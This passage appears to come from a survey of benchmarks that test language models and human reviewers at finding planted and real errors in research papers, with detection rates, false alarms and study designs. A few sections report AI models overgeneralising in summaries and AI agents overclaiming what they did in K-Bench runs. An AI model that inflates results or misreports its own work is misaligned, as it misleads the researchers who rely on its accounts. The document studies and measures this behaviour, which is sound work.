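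*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants overstatements in papers to test language models as reviewers. One edit changes a claim that a method performs comparably to earlier ones, so that it now consistently surpasses them all. Another adds "p = 0.08" to a statement that the method is significantly better. A reviewer can catch the second error from the statement alone, because 0.08 misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, but catching the first requires finding the results and comparing them with the claim.

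Overstatement is also a matter of degree, so *RIGOURATE* (2026) grades how far the claims in abstracts and introductions exceed the evidence in the paper, using peer reviewers' comments to help label the examples. It found that models can learn the task from these labels. They did better with evidence from figures and tables as well as text, though they still reasoned poorly about images. Such a tool checks claims only against the reported evidence, so it would pass an accurate description of results that were inflated by data leakage.

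Matched pairs make it possible to measure false alarms. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) uses 30 pairs of abstracts about cancer trials. One abstract in each pair contains "spin", wording that makes the results seem more favourable than they are, and the other reports the same results neutrally at about the same length. The paper also tests whether spin changes a model's interpretation of the trial and whether it carries over into a simplified version of the abstract.

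Models can also introduce overstatements. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In the X-ray experiment from the first section, a summary might turn "accuracy was higher on images from one hospital" into "the layer improves pneumonia detection".

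Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of current models' error rates. They do show that when a system writes a summary and then checks it against the paper, the checking step needs an independent test, because the same model may not notice a limitation it has just left out.

*K-Bench* (2026) had three judges assess 1,602 runs by AI agents on real scientific requests. The judges saw what each agent claimed and what it had done. Overclaiming was the most common failure, appearing in 31.4% of the assessments.

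The judges often disagreed about which runs contained overclaiming. At least one judge reported it in 54.4% of runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%. They agreed more than they would have by chance, since three independent judges who each flagged 31.4% of runs would all flag the same run only 3% of the time. But without known answers, such as those from planted overstatements, it is impossible to tell whether the strict judges raised false alarms or the lenient ones missed real problems. A laboratory that held back every run flagged by any judge would stop more than half of them, but only about one in eight if it required all three to agree.

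## How well do models find errors planted in research papers?

The best system in each of the main tests finds between 39% and 81% of planted errors. The lowest score comes from older models, but the tests also differ in which errors they include and what counts as finding one. A whole paper is harder to check than a single proposal or script, because the model has to search many pages that are mostly correct, usually without knowing what kind of mistake to look for.

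### Planting an error in a finished paper

Suppose the X-ray team from the first section had split its data properly and published a paper. A test designer could plant an error in five steps:

1. Choose a claim that the paper depends on, such as "the network is accurate on patients it has never seen".
2. Change the text that supports the claim. If the paper says that the team split the data by patient, the designer changes this to a random split of the images.
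3. Keep the rest consistent. If an appendix still says that no patient appears in two sets, a reader can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about leakage.
4. Check that the error is real and that a reader could detect it. This one is detectable if the paper still says that the 10,000 images come from 4,000 patients.
5. Write an answer key and compare the model's report with it. "The same patients may be in the training and test sets" should count as a match, but "the evaluation is limited" should not.

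Language models usually do both the planting and the matching, because doing either by hand for hundreds of papers would be slow.

### FLAWS: one broken claim per paper

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automated all five steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 planted errors in 623 papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Each model listed a paper's main claims and wrote one error to undermine each claim, changing several passages if necessary. The models were instructed to write conceptual flaws that fit the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone.

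They then discarded most of the errors:

| Errors remaining | Planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing errors the planting model rated too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After removing edits that did not match the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing errors the planting model could find | 1,560 | 632 |
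| After removing papers that would not compile | 1,287 | 468 |

Xi and colleagues kept one error per paper from each model that planted errors, which left 713 test items. In a hand-checked sample, they judged 90% of the errors planted by Gemini and 97% of those planted by GPT-5 to be valid.

Xi and colleagues discarded every planted error that the planting model could find, which has a large effect on the scores. A fresh copy of the model was told that a claim in the altered paper had been broken and looked for the error. Gemini found 47% of the errors that reached this stage, and GPT-5 found 53%. A low score on FLAWS therefore doesn't mean that models miss most planted errors.

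The model under test reads the finished PDF and returns up to ten excerpts that it thinks contain errors, with the most serious first. The answer key contains the altered passages and any others that the error affects. Xi and colleagues measure the similarity between an excerpt $y$ and a passage $x$ in the key as

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are their lengths in words. Two 20-word texts that differ in six words have a similarity of 0.7. Anything above 0.5 is a match, and so is any excerpt that a language model judges to correspond to the key. To allow for longer quotations, the program also compares parts of each text.

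This is a test of localization. A model gets credit for quoting the right passage even if it is wrong about what the mistake is. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | First excerpt only | First three | All ten | All ten, Gemini's errors | All ten, GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 28.3 |
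| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 23.4 | 13.6 |

GPT-5's lead comes largely from returning more excerpts. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine, Claude and Grok about five, and Gemini four. If only the first three excerpts count, the five models score within seven points of each other.

The first column matters most to a reviewer with little time. GPT-5's top suggestion pointed to the planted error in only 9% of papers. In the rest, its top suggestion may have been a false alarm or a real weakness in the original paper, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

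### PaperAudit-Bench: ten or more errors per paper

Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted errors more densely in *PaperAudit-Bench*, with more than ten valid errors per paper on average. They started with 220 papers chosen for oral presentation at three leading conferences in 2025, assuming these contained few obvious errors. Eight language models each made their own altered versions of the papers. The errors fall into eight categories, including altered results, invalid steps in a method, flawed experimental protocols, overstated claims and made-up references.

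Tu and colleagues report coverage, which is recall on the planted errors, and the share of a model's findings that match a planted error. This table gives averages over the eight planting models for a single pass through each of 46 papers:

| Model | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 38% |
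| Grok 4 | 31% | 47% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 20% | 50% |

In a related test on single sections of papers, most with only one planted error, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 46% of the errors when it could report just one problem, and 51% of its reports matched a planted error. With no limit on the number of reports, it found 82% of the errors, but only about 21% of its reports matched one.

A more thorough procedure also helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 54% of the errors GPT-5 had planted in a single pass, 61% when it read each section separately with a summary of the whole paper, and 70% when specialised agents divided up the work. Overstated claims and exaggerated wording were among the hardest errors to find, and the abstract was the section where errors were hardest to find. Tu and colleagues warn that the most thorough procedure can produce excessive criticism.

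Detection rates also depend heavily on which model planted the errors. In a single pass, GPT-5 found 72% of its own errors but only 37% of those planted by GLM-4.6. All ten models found more of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's, whereas in FLAWS all five models had more trouble finding GPT-5's errors than Gemini's. The filtering probably explains the difference, because in FLAWS GPT-5 had already discarded about four fifths of its errors as too easy.

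### Reviews that were not a search for errors

FLAWS and PaperAudit-Bench ask models to look for errors, but many AI reviewers are only asked to review a paper. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether such reviews change when the paper's reasoning no longer holds. According to Xi and colleagues, Dycke and Gurevych plant logical errors in papers and use a small language model to measure how much more the reviews focus on soundness. A reviewer that notices the error should criticize the soundness of the altered paper more than that of the original.

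Comparing two reviews of the same paper is a good way to exclude stock complaints, which should appear in both. But a review can discuss soundness at length without mentioning the planted error. Dycke and Gurevych's conclusion is the title of their paper, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*.

*ProReviewer* (2026) ran a more direct test on 115 of their altered papers, counting an error as found if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The best system, also called ProReviewer, found 27%. AI-Scientist-v2, which used a much larger underlying model, found 21%, a difference of only about seven papers. In some cases, ProReviewer had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review, so a low score can come from poor judgment about what to report as well as from failing to notice errors.

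Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 plant errors in research papers, then review both the original and altered versions. The altered papers had around ten errors each, but their average overall rating was only slightly lower, at 6.63 out of 10 compared with 7.27 for the originals. An editor who looked only at the rating could easily miss the errors.

The largest trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference where all 22,977 papers in the full review phase received one AI review in addition to human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, then criticises and revises its own review. The system cost less than a dollar per paper.

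Nobody knows which errors the trial's submissions contained, so the trial can't measure what share of them the system caught. Biswas and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which they planted errors in published papers, and their system found substantially more of them than a simple AI-written review did.

In a survey about the live trial, 49% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 47% said that it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find. Respondents also rated the AI reviews as somewhat more likely than human reviews to contain technical errors. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions, so it is weaker evidence than a test with known errors.

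### False alarms on unaltered papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and also examined their false alarms. The researchers took 15 machine learning papers posted on a single day in July 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. They planted 12 errors in each paper, four in each of three copies, and left a fourth copy unaltered. They did the same with 15 astrophysics papers, although one had too few equations for the mathematical errors.

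The errors were of four types (mathematical, numerical, citation and general), each with three levels of severity. For example, a subtle numerical error changed the second decimal of a number between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100.

| Share of 180 errors found in machine learning papers | One-sentence request for a review | Detailed instructions |
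|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code, an agent using Opus 4.7 | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The 978-line instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several companies' models, found 76.7% of the planted errors, which was not significantly different from GPT-5.5's 81.1%. Two small models that other researchers had trained for reviewing or error detection found less than 3%.

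These scores look much better than those on FLAWS, and part of the improvement is probably real. But many of these errors are easier to spot, since they include typos and blatant contradictions, and nobody removed the ones that a model could find. The test also leaves out missing controls and inadequate experiments, so it provides little evidence of how well models find the design flaws discussed earlier.

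Zubeldia and colleagues studied false alarms by having language models, aided by programs for numbers and equations, judge every clear objection to the unaltered copies. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of objections that are clearly wrong, not the share of sound papers flagged.

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 machine learning papers, of which 12 (9%) were clearly wrong. With the better prompt, which gave detailed instructions, it raised 69 objections. Fewer of these were clearly wrong (9), but they made up a larger share (13%). Across the stronger systems, two thirds of the objections to mathematics in the machine learning papers were wrong, so researchers should be especially careful with those.

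Skepthical's share was lower, at 4%, but its own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections, which may have favoured it. The judges put unclear cases in a separate group, so the 9% and 13% figures are closer to minimum estimates.

### Deleted text and pooled reports

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The study is useful because Litvak deleted information as well as changing it, and because he compared what different systems missed. However, it is not about machine learning, and it did not measure false positives.

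His first set of errors was so basic that the models found them all, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting text. For example, he removed a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A language model then compared each system's comments with the list of planted errors. These are some of the results:

| System | Errors found | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
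| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 |

The general-purpose models caught 91 errors when all their reports were pooled, and adding the two commercial services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit came from combining different systems. Refine.ink found the most errors that the best model had missed, but it cost about $8.77 per error found, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

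The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking still tended to miss the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all of them, and all seven were deletions. If the systems had erred independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would be about 0.015%, so together they should have caught all 100. In one case, Litvak removed the details of the study's preregistration (a plan filed in advance) and a statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, and no system raised the possibility that the researchers had left something out.

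This fits the earlier evidence that models have trouble noticing a missing baseline or ablation. Litvak also points to AbsenceBench, a test in which models did poorly at identifying the deleted parts of a document even when given the original. But it's not clear that a reviewer should object to every such omission. Many sound papers never include a statement about unreported measures, and a checker that flagged every paper without one would raise many false alarms.

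Pooling also increases the number of comments someone has to read. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Without knowing how many comments were correct, we can't tell whether catching 93 errors instead of 71 was worth the extra work. A laboratory could keep only the problems that several systems report, but it would then lose the errors that only one system finds, and catching those is the reason for pooling.

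*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers, from sign flips to misinterpreted results. Litvak reports that the papers came from eight subject areas and that the best configuration found 71.6% of the errors, which is close to the best score in Litvak's own test. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the two tests used different errors, and both scores depend on how hard the designers made the errors to find.

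### Traces of the editing model

A model may find a planted error because the edit looks odd. In PaperAudit-Bench, each edit replaces only the first occurrence of a passage. If the same number or statement appears elsewhere in the paper, it stays unchanged there, so a model can find the error by looking for contradictions.

Models may be better at finding errors they planted themselves. Tu and colleagues tested ten models in single-pass mode, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best balance of coverage and matches on the errors it had planted. It did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on errors from each of the other seven planting models. When Xi and colleagues estimate their overall ranking, they guard against this effect by leaving out results where a model searched for errors it had planted.

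Training on planted errors could make scores harder to interpret. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to find planted errors in sections of papers. Its coverage of those errors rose from 41% to 57%, and the share of its findings that matched a planted error rose from 39% to 63%. The test papers came from a different conference than the training papers, but their errors came mainly from GPT-5 and o4-mini, which had also planted errors in the training set. One judge model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. Qwen3-8B may have learned to find errors, to recognise those models' edits, or to write reports that the judge accepts.

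A good control would be to have the model that plants the errors also reword sound passages without introducing an error. If a checker flags many of these passages, it is reacting to the editing.

### Genuine errors and lenient judges

As with planted bugs, the answer key omits errors that were already there, so the share of findings that match a planted error is lower than true precision. Zubeldia and colleagues' results suggest that the difference can be large. All 131 of GPT-5.5's objections concerned papers with no planted errors. Only 12 were clearly wrong, but counting unmatched objections as false alarms would have made its precision zero.

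That rate may not hold for PaperAudit-Bench, which used other models and more carefully selected papers, but GPT-5's true precision there is probably well above the measured 35%. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports the same problem with SPOT, a test based on acknowledged errors in published papers, where a model's correct finding can be missing from the answer key.

A lenient judge inflates scores by counting vague complaints as matches. In FLAWS this effect seems small. Xi and colleagues checked the automatic scoring against 253 cases on which two human annotators agreed. The annotators counted 63 errors as found, while the automatic scoring counted 68, wrongly crediting six and missing one.

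The other tests have less support from human checks. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judge models from different companies, which all agreed in 93.5% of cases, but they compared the verdicts with a person's on only one paper. Litvak checked a few matches by hand. GPT-5.5 produced 50 or more comments per paper in his test, so one could easily resemble a planted error by accident. Running the same matching procedure on reviews of the unaltered papers would show how often this happens.

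### Planted errors and natural ones

Recall on planted errors depends on the mix of errors the designer chose, even if the scoring is perfect. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 66.7% of the general errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' machine learning papers but only 13.3% of the citation errors. Its overall recall would be 56% if a fifth of the errors were citation errors and the rest general ones, and 24% if those proportions were reversed.

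Nobody knows the right mix of error types to plant. Litvak spread his errors evenly over the categories in his list, and he points out that the kinds models miss may be the most common or the most important in real papers. Counting the errors models find in real papers can't settle this, because that count leaves out the errors they can't find.

Natural errors also differ from planted ones in having survived their authors' attempts to find them. *PRISMM-Bench*, a test built from inconsistencies that human reviewers pointed out, argues that synthetic errors lack the complexity of real ones. *SciReview* has subject experts plant plausible conceptual errors and exclude any that a reader could find by looking something up. Using experts should reduce the traces left by an editing model, but it costs more per error, and the designer still chooses the errors.

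## How many planted errors do human reviewers catch?

In three experiments at medical journals, reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the serious planted errors. The best models score higher on planted errors, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because the reviewers were doing ordinary peer review and nobody had told them to look for planted errors.

### Three experiments at medical journals

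For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which a drug seemed to relieve migraine. They included 10 major errors, serious enough to undermine the conclusions, and 13 minor ones, then sent the report to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who responded missed about two thirds of the major errors. Of these reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, and about 7% recommended acceptance.

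Godlee and two colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Nobody found more than five and 16% found none, according to *Peer review*, an editorial by the journal's editor (Smith, 1997).

The experiment tested whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote the paper, or if they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, with group averages between 1.7 and 2.1. The Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) describe one group that received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. This group did about as well as the others, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low scores.

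For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited about 600 *BMJ* reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a later analysis of which errors the reviewers caught. In all three papers, they most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning participants that can make the groups differ from the start. It is the medical counterpart of a confounded comparison in machine learning. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues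 warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch most major errors, particularly those about the context of the study.

| | Reviews returned | Major errors planted | Average caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | About a third |
| Godlee | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 (29 to 33%) |

### What a day of training changed

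After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues invited one group of reviewers to a full-day workshop and sent another group a package to study at home. A control group received no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

Two to three months later, all three groups reviewed the second paper. Reviewers with the home package found 3.14 of the nine major errors on average, the workshop group found 2.96, and the control group found 2.13. Training raised the share caught from about 24% to about 34%. On the third paper, roughly six months after that, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, respectively. The differences were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the reviewers' first scores and for multiple testing.

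The averages for the later papers may be slightly inflated, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group did so, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the control group. All the papers deserved rejection, so training may have improved reviewers' judgement or just made them harsher towards every paper. The trial couldn't distinguish the two because it included no sound papers. The increase in errors found is better evidence that the training worked, although a reviewer who lists more complaints will also find more of the planted errors.

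Longer training may help reviewers more. At the Peer Review Congress, van Rooyen and colleagues presented a study of 286 pairs of reviews in which reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The training may not be the cause, since people who choose it may differ in other ways.

### Why reviewers may see more than they report

A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. Greenhalgh, one of the reviewers in Godlee's experiment, later wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had told the editors the paper had fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to provide more. The editors never asked for more, so her list could score at most three out of eight, however many errors she had noticed.

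Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped looking once they found a fatal flaw. But this can't explain all the missed errors. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection would not have stopped for that reason, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. They probably overlooked the major errors or thought they didn't matter.

Reviewers also had limited time. In the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers spent 117 minutes on average and untrained reviewers spent 109, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. In that time, they had to understand the study, judge whether it was worth publishing and write a report.

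Reviewers' expectations can affect how hard they look for errors and how many they catch. Some reviewers in the *BMJ* trial discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed the papers must be good, while others guessed that somebody had corrupted them and searched harder. Emerson and colleagues compared reviews of two versions of a fabricated paper, one reporting a positive result and the other no effect. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers found more errors in the no-effect version and rated the methods of the positive version more highly.

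#### When readers know they are looking for mistakes

Reviewers can miss most errors even when told to look for them. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to check the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that can't both be true. The study contained 39 discrepancies, all natural rather than planted. The readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% of the readers found none.

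Readers could find some of the discrepancies with arithmetic alone. One table reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Another implied that a patient scored −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values, and none of the 260 readers noticed. Even the discrepancy that readers noticed most often was missed by 82% of them.

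This is limited evidence about expert reviewers, because half of the readers were medical students and the median time spent was 20 minutes. Only 30% reported looking for discrepancies in both main tables, although the instructions had asked them to examine the tables. But even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Limited time and unclear instructions therefore can't fully explain low catch rates, at least for numerical errors, which a program can often check much more easily.

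The study also shows that an answer key can be incomplete. Cole and colleagues had found 37 discrepancies by studying the paper at length, and the readers found two that they had missed.

#### One reviewer and a panel

The averages describe single reviewers, whereas journals usually ask several. If each reviewer catches 30% of the errors independently, three reviewers together catch $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%. But reviewers tend to notice the same errors. Suppose that half of the errors are easy ones that each reviewer catches 50% of the time, and the other half are hard ones that each catches 10% of the time. The average for one reviewer is still 30%, but three reviewers together catch

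$$\frac{(1 - 0.5^3) + (1 - 0.9^3)}{2} \approx 57\%.$$

Human reviewers catch 88% of the easy errors but only 27% of the hard ones. Comparing one model with one reviewer understates how many errors a journal's panel of reviewers would catch, though adding reviewers helps least with the errors that are hardest to find.

### Agreement is not error detection

Well-known experiments on peer review in machine learning measured how often committees agree, rather than how many errors reviewers catch. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. In a smaller experiment in 2014, the figure was about 26%. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or 37.5%, so the real committees agreed more often than chance,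 but not by a wide margin.

These experiments did not plant any errors, so they can't measure recall, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Two reviewers might agree about the X-ray experiment even though both missed that some patients appear in both the training and test sets. Two others might both notice this leak but disagree about whether the paper is fixable.

In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who did not know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, but they found no fewer errors. Reviewers' recommendations can therefore change without any change in how many errors they find. An AI reviewer whose ratings match human decisions may likewise be poor at finding mistakes, because it could match them by predicting which topics and results reviewers like.

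### What a fair comparison with models would require

The three medical experiments are more than two decades old, and none involved code or trained models. The planted errors in design and interpretation closely resemble errors in machine learning, but the experiments are a poor basis for estimating how often a machine learning reviewer would catch a leaked test set or an untuned baseline.

Two of the benchmarks discussed earlier, LimitGen and *Tampered ML*, tested people and models on the same machine learning material, but neither establishes how people compare with models. Generic criticisms could score highly in LimitGen, and the people who judged pairs from *Tampered ML* saw a sample weighted towards pairs that strong models had got wrong.

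A fair comparison would have to meet several conditions:

- People and models review the same papers, some altered and some not, and no reviewer sees both versions of a paper. The papers should be unpublished, because a person can look up the original, as some *BMJ* reviewers did, and a model may have memorised it.
- The human reviewers work in the field of the paper. Otherwise the test compares a model with people whom no editor would have asked.
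- Both sides receive the same instructions. Detailed instructions can raise a model's recall considerably, as they did for GPT-5.5, so it would be unfair to give them to a model and then compare it with people doing an ordinary review. The best design would try both an ordinary review and an explicit search for errors on both sides.
- Both sides get the same time or the same budget, and the study reports which. If a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, a two-hour review costs $120, while the AI reviews at AAAI-26 cost less than a dollar each. A comparison at equal cost would pit one human review against more than a hundred AI reviews, but somebody would have to read all of those, and that time belongs in the budget too.
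- Judges who don't know whether a comment came from a person or a model decide whether it is correct. They should also credit real errors that nobody planted. The share of sound papers that each side wrongly rejects should appear next to its recall.

The last condition matters most for interpreting the medical results, because all of the test papers were flawed. The human reviewers may have raised far fewer false alarms than the models, but these experiments don't show whether they did. The results therefore don't establish that people are worse than models overall.

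Such a study would also need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a recall of 30% from one of 40%, each side needs to face about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{0.1^2} \approx 353$$

planted errors. With nine errors per paper, that is 40 reviews on each side if every error is an independent test. A careful reader tends to find several errors in the same paper and a hurried one tends to miss several, so the real number is higher. It is well within reach for a large conference, which already has thousands of reviewers and could ask some of them to volunteer.

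## How well do models find real errors in published papers?

Recent models can find several real mistakes in a typical machine learning paper, though most of the mistakes they find are minor. Nobody knows what share of the serious errors the models miss, because no published paper comes with a complete list of its errors. A test on naturally occurring errors therefore has an incomplete answer key, unlike a test on planted errors.

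### Where the answer keys come from

| Source of the key | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal and retraction notices | Errors that the authors did not think were fatal, and notices too vague to use |
| Public comments that the authors acknowledged | Errors that the authors dispute or ignore |
| Corrections in later versions of a paper | Errors that the authors never went back to fix |
| Experts who check a model's reports | Errors that the model did not report |

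The first three sources also leave out errors nobody has noticed. If the X-ray team from the first section never learns of the leak in its data split, no answer key will list it, and a model that reports it will be marked wrong.

Answer keys based on authors' admissions also shrink a lot during filtering. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of critical errors. Many authors wrote only that the paper had "some mistakes". A language model picked out 2,190 withdrawal notices that seemed to specify the error, and manual review reduced these to 1,225. The review excluded errors that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data.

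Those exclusions are fair to the model, but they leave out many kinds of error that occur in machine learning experiments. About half of the remaining papers were in mathematics. Testing whether models can find bugs in code requires other datasets, such as SciCoQA, which *Dude* (2026) uses and which contains mismatches between papers and their code.

Corrections in later versions of papers are also a source of smaller errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, introduces MathErrataBench, which has 717 issues from 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. Most of the issues come from authors' own corrections, and almost a third are overclaims, where a paper states more than it shows. The benchmark rates an issue as minor if a short, routine fix leaves every substantive claim as strong as before, and as serious if a full repair would take an essentially new proof or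 a major loss of content. Its answer key is incomplete by design, so it measures only recall and does not penalise models for reporting issues outside the key. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does compute precision against a similar key, but treats the results as lower bounds.

### SPOT: errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, the best-known test of this kind. The researchers built it from withdrawn preprints and comments on PubPeer, a site where readers report problems in published papers. They kept a PubPeer comment only if the criticized paper's authors had acknowledged the mistake, and every error had to be identifiable from the paper alone. They chose mostly papers from 2024 or later so that models were less likely to have seen the corrections in training.

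This left 83 papers from ten scientific fields, with 91 errors. Authors corrected 59 of the errors with a published erratum, and the other 32 led to retractions. The errors fall into six types:

- 37 errors in equations or proofs
- 27 duplicated or manipulated figures
- 18 inconsistencies between numbers in the text, tables and figures
- 4 errors in statistical reporting
- 3 wrongly identified materials
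- 2 flaws in the experimental setup, such as a missing control

SPOT therefore includes almost no examples of the design flaws and unsupported comparisons discussed in earlier sections. A high score would show that a model can check mathematics and figures.

The model gets the whole paper, including its images, and lists every error with its location. A report counts as correct only if the location matches the key and a language model judges that both describe the same error. Every other report counts as a false alarm. These are averages over eight runs with models from early 2025:

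| Model | Recall | Precision | Found in at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

o3's recall and precision together imply that it made about 300 reports per run, or between three and four per paper, of which fewer than 20 matched the key.

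The models were also inconsistent. Son and colleagues gave each model a confidence score for each paper, based on how many of the eight runs found the known errors. Of 498 combinations of model and paper, only two reached full confidence, both with o3. On a separate measure, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt and 37.8% in four. If it had found the same errors every time, four runs would also have found 18.4%. If each run had had an independent 18.4% chance of finding each error, four runs would have found $1 - 0.816^4$, or 56%. The actual figure is about halfway between the two, so o3 found some errors more readily than others, but a single run that reported no errors was very weak evidence that a paper had none. Four runs would roughly double the number of errors found, but would produce more than 1,000 reports to check, including duplicates.

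The averages also hide large differences between types of error. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. When Son and colleagues gave the models only the page with the error, in 36 cases outside mathematics, recall rose by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 points for o3. Models apparently overlook some errors in a long paper that they can recognise on a single page.

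### Later scores on the same papers

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the part of SPOT that covers equations and proofs, which has 29 errors from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT splits a paper into thematic segments and gives the denser ones more computation. Separate agents review each segment with the full paper as context, and a final agent merges their reports and uses web search to check for made-up references and theorems.

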